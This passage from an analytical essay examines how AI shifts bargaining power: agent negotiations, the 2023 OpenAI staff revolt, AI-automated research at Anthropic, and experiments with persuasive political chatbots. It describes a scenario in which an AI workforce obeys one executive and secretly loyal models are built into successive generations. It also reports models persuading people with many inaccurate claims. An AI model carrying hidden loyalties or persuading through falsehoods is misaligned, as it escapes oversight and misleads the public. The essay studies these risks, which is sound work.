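Their results also complicate the lesson of Project Deal, which compared two models from one company. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did get more. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But across companies, Qwen's flagship got only 27% as the seller, even though it was about as good as GPT-5.2 at finding deals with a large total gain. More capable models mainly increased that total. Before subtracting losses from delay, the flagships realised 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest models 91.0%, so a buyer and a seller can both benefit from upgrading.

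Instructions also affect how well an agent negotiates. Every agent in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and only the instructions differed. The 2025 version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations between agents designed by 253 people. The final version, which MIT Sloan says appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers more than 180,000. In the earlier version, agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each, while assertive agents claimed more. The best all-round agent was told to prepare before it started talking, by working out its own walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities. It claimed more value than 93% of its rivals, and its opponents were still satisfied.

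In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. The difference may come from how much effort people put into their instructions. Anthropic's staff gave theirs in an interview of less than ten minutes, whereas the competitors had five days to test and refine theirs for the final round. The designer of the prompt-injection agent worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. A corporation can hire someone with that expertise, which a customer using the same model usually can't do.

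### Will cheap access close the gap?

Cheap access to mid-tier models should eliminate the worst errors fairly quickly, since the ones Liang and Xu tested almost never signed loss-making contracts. The best negotiator need not be a frontier model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models lost most of their comparisons with the two strongest programs that were not language models. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (2026), Qian, Zhu and colleagues similarly found that custom-built agents using Bayesian statistics extracted more surplus than humans or language models, although other players often rejected their aggressive offers. A consumer organisation could in principle give such a program to its members.

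Recent language models still differ widely in how well they bargain. Among the models in *TERMS-Bench* that closed at least 97% of the deals they should have, scores for the surplus obtained ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who sees only that his agent nearly always closes the deal can't tell how good its terms are. If people don't notice when they get worse terms, as Project Deal tentatively suggests, they have little reason to switch agents. Cheap access will probably do more to narrow the gap between models than the gap between a firm that bargains thousands of times and a customer who bargains once.

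### When one side can't walk away

An agent's skill affects only where the price ends up between the two limits, and the limits depend on each side's fallback. If the buyer in the example finds the same product elsewhere for 70, he won't pay more than that, so even a seller's agent that knows everything can gain at most 10 per deal instead of 39. If he instead has no alternative and needs the product tonight, his limit rises to 150. Two equally skilled agents would then settle at about 105, which is more than the all-knowing agent could get from him before.

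Most of these experiments provide little evidence about unequal fallbacks. Liang and Xu set both sides' fallbacks to zero, and the employees in Anthropic's experiment didn't urgently need what their agents bought. One employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. But Liang and Xu varied patience by telling both agents how quickly a deal lost value for each side. Patience explained 90% of the variation in the split that they could attribute to their design. The model's capability, the buyer's level of demand and who made the first offer together explained the other 10%. This suggests that patience, a long-recognized source of bargaining power, can outweigh differences in skill. However, the agents knew each other's patience, while a real negotiator could bluff about it.

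Competition between sellers protects a buyer only if the buyer's agent compares their offers. In Microsoft's simulated market, agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

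### Equal AI against the government

Fallbacks are especially unequal when a person faces the state. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory or legal case, should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government may use in that case. He suggests building this into the Administrative Procedure Act (the law on how US agencies make decisions), due process protections or the constitutional right to a lawyer. Companies like his would presumably supply much of the AI.

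The proposal is stronger than a promise of cheap access because it requires the citizen's AI to match the government's. A government could comply by giving people better AI or by using weaker AI itself. Equal AI would probably help most in disputes that depend on legal work, such as finding a missed deadline or a precedent. But Liang and Xu's results suggest that equal models can still produce unequal outcomes, and an agency may have specialists to instruct its model and records the citizen has never seen. The citizen could still lose a licence or go to prison, while the official risks far less. The right also would not cover disputes with a landlord, an employer or an insurer, where many people are more likely to face a stronger agent.

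## Working without staff: OpenAI's employees in 2023 and AI research in 2026

Most firms can survive one employee complaining or resigning over a decision, but few could easily lose most of their staff. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day. The Associated Press, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature was genuine. By the end of that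 week Altman was chief executive again, as Hetzner (2023) reported in Fortune.

The staff had an unusually good fallback. Their letter, which SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes, said Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee. Those who signed didn't have to fear unemployment, and if everyone moved together, they could continue the same work with the same colleagues. The board would then have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees. The research scientist Noam Brown wrote that without Altman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

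According to the letter, the directors had at first told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. This made it hard to threaten them with the company's collapse. But Microsoft's offer weakened their position, because the staff would have gone on building the same technology at a company the directors had no say in.

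Investors as well as staff wanted Altman back, and Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Mobile World Live reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter. The staff didn't get everything they asked for, since another of those directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Still, it is difficult to see how the board could have held out against 97% of its workforce.

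### Weaker protests

Most staff protests have much less leverage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google had more than 80,000 employees and could easily have carried on without the protesters, but it decided not to renew the contract. The contract was small, so Google lost little by giving it up, and the Pentagon continued with other contractors. In 2025 Google dropped the pledge it had made after the protest not to build AI weapons.

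A single resignation takes away very little work but can attract a lot of attention. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that his departure added to public anxiety about AI in the week when Amodei and Altman both called for slower development. Employees who leave can influence public opinion in this way even if their employer doesn't need them.

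Job candidates also have leverage. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he claims that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The tactic also depends on companies still needing to hire.

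### How much of the research AI does

AI laboratories are a good place to look for early signs of staff losing this kind of leverage, because they are trying to automate their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of the work while a person gives it a general instruction and monitors it. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and nothing was at AL5.

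Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index describes how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work goes. Having 26% of tasks at AL4 doesn't mean Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers.

OpenAI used a different yardstick the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026) it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, so the intern needs a fair amount of supervision. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028,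 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Twice as fast, or 1.4 times

The best outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

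The main published evidence is an index that combines benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this is lower because Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

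In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, contrasts this with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The card's figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with METR's. Employees with access to the best internal model reported a much larger effect on their own work, telling METR that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

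METR drew those answers from informal Slack polls and interviews, though it had already objected to similar evidence. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report (METR, 2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and people's general difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. The amount of code written is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic need not mean a large speed-up in research. If researchers spend half their time coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, even instantaneous coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects. The rest of the extra code would come from ideas that previously weren't worth the time to code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

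Outsiders can't settle the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". On 9 November Anthropic wrote, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the company's own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The next day it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this second claim on the models it expects to build.

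AI is most likely speeding up research, but only moderately. Even METR's higher figure is for a laboratory full of people who use AI, so it doesn't measure how much research AI could do if those people left.

### What a walkout would cost

Suppose a laboratory and its staff produce 100 together and nothing apart, so under the even-split formula each side gets 50. AI tools then double their joint output but are useless without people to direct them, so each side gets 100. If the AI improves until it can produce 150 without staff, keeping the staff adds only 50, of which they get 25.

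So the staff's bargaining power can double before it collapses. In this example they do worse than before AI only once the AI alone produces more than 100, which is everything the laboratory used to produce with them. (If other employers automate too, a rescue like Microsoft's also becomes less likely.)

The evidence from 2026 fits the first stage better than the second. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a company study, found that interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked in August. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent about 80% of their session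 time waiting for a human. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar bottleneck in programming, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. When review is the bottleneck, a reviewer who walks out holds up far more work than a programmer would have in 2023.

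Newcomers are in a worse position. Junior posts fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring. The company could still be hiring as many juniors as before if total hiring grew enough, and a maturing company might want more senior people anyway. Lawyers processed more contracts and salespeople closed more deals as they adopted AI. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and autonomy, which suggests that experienced staff complement the technology for now. All of this comes from one AI company studying the effects of its own product, so it is weak evidence about ordinary employers.

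Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, according to The Decoder. Each of the 100 might be very hard to replace, and they could easily organise a walkout. But an employer can choose 100 people for their loyalty and make them all rich, which it can't do with 100,000. There would also be fewer people to notice wrongdoing. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its most-used internal platform. Its retrospective monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and humans see about 50 of the most serious cases.

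### If the agents had been OpenAI's staff

If AI agents had done nearly all of OpenAI's work in November 2023, the staff's letter would have made little difference. The outcome would have depended on whose instructions the agents followed. The directors would have won easily if the agents obeyed whoever the board appointed, but if they obeyed Altman, he could have kept running the company even after the board formally dismissed him.

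Davidson and colleagues use the term "singular loyalty" for an AI workforce that obeys one person or a small group above the law and the institution it serves. They don't expect this by default, since there will be pressure to make AI systems follow laws and ethical norms. But in one of their scenarios, an AI company is building a system to replace senior staff. Its engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, but managers persuade the company that ethical limits would hurt productivity. The system then carries out any legal instruction, including some that any decent engineer would have refused.

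Full automation of AI research could make matters worse, because an executive could have the AI build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models without involving any human developer who might refuse or tell a journalist. A secretly loyal generation could then help corrupt the next. Davidson and colleagues concede that current methods for creating hidden loyalties are crude and easy to detect, and that detection will also improve. But an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the company's would still be at a disadvantage.

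### A million workers or ten billion

An employer who wanted to do without people would need a lot of AI. The estimate by Davidson and colleagues, one million to ten billion copies at the largest AI company by 2030, comes from a short calculation. They take a forecast by Epoch AI of computing power equivalent to 100 million H100s (a type of Nvidia chip), each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and in use 40% of the time. That makes about 10^23 operations a second. They divide this by the computation a human brain performs, which published estimates put between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second:

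10^23 / 10^17 = 10^6, or one million

10^23 / 10^13 = 10^10, or ten billion

Most of the uncertainty comes from the comparison with the brain. If there were half as many chips as forecast, the number of copies would only halve. But the brain's computation is hard to estimate, and the calculation also assumes that AI will get as much useful work out of each operation as a brain does. If an AI that matches an expert needs 100 times as many operations, the range drops to between 10,000 and 100 million copies. That ratio depends on how efficient future models are, so nobody can derive it from neurons.

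Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end of the range because they think recent progress supports the smaller estimates of brain computation, and they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain once it speeds up its own development. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so they convert the range into the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion full-time workers.

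They cite an estimate that 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The low end of their range is a quarter of that number. Matching the world's researchers takes about four million copies, which is possible if each copy uses less than about 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second. Most of the range of estimates for the brain's computation is below that. Exceeding the world's researchers a hundredfold requires each copy to use less than about 2.4 × 10^14 operations a second. The claim that one company could outwork all human researchers is therefore fairly robust, provided that expert-level AI as efficient as a brain arrives by 2030. The more dramatic claims also require the brain's computation to be in the lower part of its range.

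The calculation also assigns every chip to AI workers. A company that uses half its chips to train new models or serve customers would have half as many workers. Ten billion AI researchers would still have to share laboratories and computers for their experiments, so they might discover far less than their number suggests. METR found no convincing evidence that Anthropic would run short of computation for experiments within a year, but that finding covers only one company and may not hold for ten billion workers.

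### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. Governments tax that income and depend on the people who earn it. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that AI could end this dependence. If AI does the work, states and companies would lose much of their reason to invest in people's education, health and goodwill.

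Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse". A government that gets its revenue from oil needs a small workforce at the wells and soldiers to guard them. It can neglect everyone else, and people who pay little tax can't threaten to withhold it. Some oil-rich Gulf monarchies spend generously on their citizens but give them little say in politics. Those citizens have comfortable incomes but little bargaining power, and they depend on the ruler staying generous.

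Norway is the exception people usually cite. It had a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Political scientists also disagree about how general the resource curse is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Countries that depend on oil may have been badly governed before they came to depend on it.

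Norway shows that a democracy can survive a windfall that takes few workers to produce. But it is a less reassuring precedent for AI, because most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay tax on their earnings. Oil money made the government somewhat less dependent on those taxes, but it still needed just as many nurses, teachers and police. AI that could also do those jobs would be a much harder test of Norway's democratic institutions.

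### One country ahead of the rest

A similar argument applies between states. A country that doesn't need foreign workers or customers has less reason to compromise with other countries, and it might also become much richer than them. Tom Davidson and colleagues mention sustained faster growth as one way a power with superintelligent AI could come to dominate the world. Davidson has since developed the argument at Forethought, a research organisation.

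With ordinary growth, a head start doesn't increase by itself. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the one that is twice as large stays twice as large. But AI workers can produce more chips and robots, which provide more AI workers, and the extra workers can also improve the technology. Growth might then speed up as an economy gets bigger. In a simple version, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size Y:

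growth rate = k × Y

Suppose one economy starts at 100 and initially grows at 10% a year, while another starts at 50 and initially grows at 5%. If each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the first reaches 1,000 after nine years and the second only about 91. The larger economy's lead grows from 2:1 to 11:1 without it taking anything from the smaller one.

The formula gives the first economy infinite size in year ten, so its growth must hit some limit before then. The argument depends on how far the leader gets before it runs short of energy, minerals or land. It also assumes that other countries don't catch up by buying or copying the technology, or slow the leader by refusing to sell it what it needs. Making advanced chips currently requires suppliers in several countries, so other countries would have some bargaining power at the beginning, when it would be most useful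 to them.

### Robots, votes and shares

Software can't repair a power line or unload a ship. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers, but they admit that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, electricians and dockworkers might have more leverage than before, since the data centres would depend on them. Regulations, professional licences and distrust would also slow the replacement of workers. It isn't clear how long these obstacles would delay it, since AI that speeds up research could speed up research on robots too.

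People who no longer have useful work would still have legal rights, including an equal vote. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, and anyone with a pension or savings may already own part of those companies. This is probably the best reply to Drago and Laine, who themselves want stronger democratic institutions and more widely shared AI.

But a right is only useful if somebody enforces it. Tax inspectors have to collect the tax, courts have to rule against powerful companies, and as a last resort soldiers have to refuse an order to ignore the courts. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive, but for five days they couldn't find enough people willing to work under that decision. If AI did the work of the inspectors and the soldiers, a government that wanted to ignore an election would not be held back by a shortage of willing people.

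## Persuading: experiments with political chatbots

A party that can change voters' minds doesn't need to ignore the result of an election. A campaign that persuades a voter gets her support without offering her anything new, much as Aruna could get a higher price by making Mohan want her house more. Campaigns have always tried to do this, but talking to voters one by one takes a lot of staff or volunteers. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so researchers have tried to measure how much one conversation changes people's views.

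### Measuring a change of mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The models ranged in size from one that could run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most capable at the time.

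Each participant rated some statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, explained the rating, talked to the model and then rated the statements again. There were 707 issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions, and the model had instructions to argue for one position whatever the participant thought. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended up 10 points higher than it otherwise would have, not that 10% of people changed sides.

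Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two American studies, but those were much smaller.

### Bigger models, further training and better instructions

Models trained with ten times as much computation were about 1.6 points more persuasive. The later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That is more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase in computation on the same trend.

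Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made no clear difference. It worked better to train a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of Meta's open-weight Llama models. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were so similar that there was less to choose from.

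Instructions mattered about as much as this extra training did for Llama. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to use facts and evidence. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction, as did models told to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

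Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point. The models received the participant's first rating and explanation, and in some versions nine further details, such as age and party. Argyle and co-authors similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate their accuracy. The web-search version's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not.

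The more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The March 2025 version was also considerably less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, given the model, training and instructions, had an effect of 15.9 points. They contained about 22 claims each, almost 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

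A likely explanation is that persuasion depends on the number of claims, and a model that has to produce many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to help. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. When they gave models of different sizes the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable. But a developer who trains only for persuasion has no particular reason to avoid it.

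### Voters in three countries

Attitudes to a policy may be easier to move than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections. In the United States, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 people to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

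In Canada and Poland the gap was about 10 points. These figures compare two opposing chatbots, so the effect of one chatbot compared with no conversation is probably closer to half that. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland, which supports the idea that the chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them information.

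The largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelics. Among 193 people without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote ended up 23 points more favourable to the measure than those whose chatbot argued for a no vote. Most Americans already had a firm opinion of Trump but had probably thought much less about psychedelics. Chatbots may therefore have more influence on obscure ballot questions and little-known candidates than on presidential elections.

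Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. It also quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who point out that the models spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful. If a model makes more errors when arguing for one side, two campaigns that use it in the same way won't mislead voters equally.

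### Against debate champions and fundraisers

An effect of several points matters more if skilled humans can't match it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, in which 6,923 people chatted with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

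Ordinary internet users moved people's attitudes by 4.7 points, and the AI moved them by 8.2 points more than that. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved attitudes by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

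The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver, and it might be smaller in a spoken conversation. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with prepared answers might do better than they did.

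Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Those whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were about as likely as others to think their partner had lied or made things up. Voters who can't detect errors can't punish a campaign for them, so accuracy depends largely on the people who build and run the chatbot.

The last experiment tested behaviour by comparing the AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving away real money, but at most £1, and people may be harder to persuade when more is at stake.

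The effects mostly faded. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the later experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

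### From points to votes

The share of Lin and colleagues' participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after they talked to the pro-Carney chatbot. Among one million voters, changes of this size could mean 21,000 more votes for Harris or 50,000 more for Carney. Both percentages compare answers before and after the conversation, without a neutral control group, so they may be somewhat too high or too low.

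Most people will never start a conversation with a campaign's chatbot. Suppose 5% do, a month before the election, and 40% of the effect remains on election day, as in the 2025 study. Suppose the other side's messages then undo half of that.

| Assumption added at each step | Votes gained, US effect | Votes gained, Canadian effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to the chatbot | 21,000 | 50,000 |
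| Only 5% do | 1,050 | 2,500 |
| 40% of the effect is left on election day | 420 | 1,000 |
| Counter-messages undo half of it | 210 | 500 |

Together the discounts remove 99% of the effect. If the conversations took place 5 to 10 months before the election and only 15% of the effect survived, the last row would be about 80 and 190 votes. The effect on the margin could be up to twice as large, because a voter who switches from the rival also reduces the rival's total by one.

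A few hundred votes per million rarely decide an election, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes out of almost six million. In an electorate of that size, the smaller US effect would produce about 1,250 votes after all the discounts.

The 5% and the 50% for counter-messages are guesses, but there is some evidence for the fading. The 5% matters most. If the chatbot were part of an assistant that half of the voters already used, the last row would be ten times as large. The chatbot could also repeat its arguments in the final week, leaving little time for them to fade. People might learn to ignore political arguments from AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

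The example also shows how much human help a campaign could do without. The median conversation in the policy experiments took 14 minutes, and 50,000 conversations of that length would take about 11,700 hours. At the £140 an hour the researchers paid their canvassers, that would cost £1.6 million. A campaign can save money by using volunteers, but they have to believe in the candidate and may stop turning up if he does something they find shameful. A chatbot's help doesn't depend on such loyalty, although its developer may restrict what it will argue.

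### An assistant that knows its user for years

Amodei expects far larger effects from future AI. He imagines a personal assistant that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. He writes that models much more powerful than those of early 2026 could probably brainwash "many (most?) people" into any ideology. A ruler could then keep the population loyal under repression that most people would otherwise rebel against.

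As evidence, he points to users who treat chatbots as girlfriends and to "AI psychosis", a term for cases in which conversations with a chatbot seem to feed a person's delusions. These cases suggest that chatbots can strongly influence some people, but they don't show that anyone can choose the direction of that influence or that it would work on most people.

The political experiments are a long way from testing his claim. A typical participant spent about a quarter of an hour or less discussing one policy with a stranger. The fading of the effects counts against Amodei, but an assistant could return to the subject every week. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, and 40% of any shift is left after a month. With one conversation a month, the total right after each conversation levels off at

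10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

With one a week, about 80% of the shift survives until the next conversation, and the total levels off at

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points

Weekly conversations could turn a modest effect into a very large one if the twentieth conversation works as well as the first. Later conversations might work less well, because the assistant would run out of new arguments and the user might get annoyed, or they might work better, because the user has come to trust the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

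The weak results for personalisation don't refute Amodei either. Someone's age and party reveal much less about her than five years of her messages. But she would also have friends, newspapers and perhaps a second assistant, and even a 50-point shift on one policy is a much smaller change than adopting a new ideology. Amodei's scenario is more plausible under a government that also controls those other sources.

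### If both sides have a chatbot

Persuasion gives a party little extra power if its opponent can persuade equally well. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot gained 2.1 points for Harris and the pro-Trump chatbot gained 1.4 for Trump. If both campaigns had reached the same number of voters, Harris would have gained a net 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. No participant talked to both chatbots, so it isn't certain that the effects would cancel in the same person.

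One side could have a better model, but the 2025 results suggest that size alone would give it a fairly small advantage, since ten times the computation added only 1.6 points. A secret training method might add more, but the small Llama model's gains show that a group with modest resources can come close to a recent commercial model. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists against richer opponents.

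Private data might be a more lasting advantage, though perhaps in the form of conversation records rather than the personal details people usually worry about. The training method that worked best for Llama needed tens of thousands of conversations and a record of how much each had changed someone's mind. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more of these than a rival campaign. The AI Security Institute doesn't let researchers share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

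Sole access to the audience probably matters most. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness. In the worked example, a campaign that reaches 50% of voters with the weaker US effect gains more than four times as many votes as one that reaches 5% with the Canadian effect. If only one side can reach people through the assistant they use every day, the other side also has less chance to respond.

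The company that supplies the chatbot can benefit even when both campaigns have equal access to it. The company could decide which positions the chatbot will argue for, so both campaigns would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. If it also owns a social network, it could influence which arguments people see.

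## Deciding what people see: Grok and X

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on his social network X (formerly Twitter) when users tag it in their posts. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs editors and reporters to cooperate, and some may refuse or resign, whereas the owner of a chatbot or a feed may need only a few engineers. Many people already get news from AI. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally.

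### Where an owner can intervene

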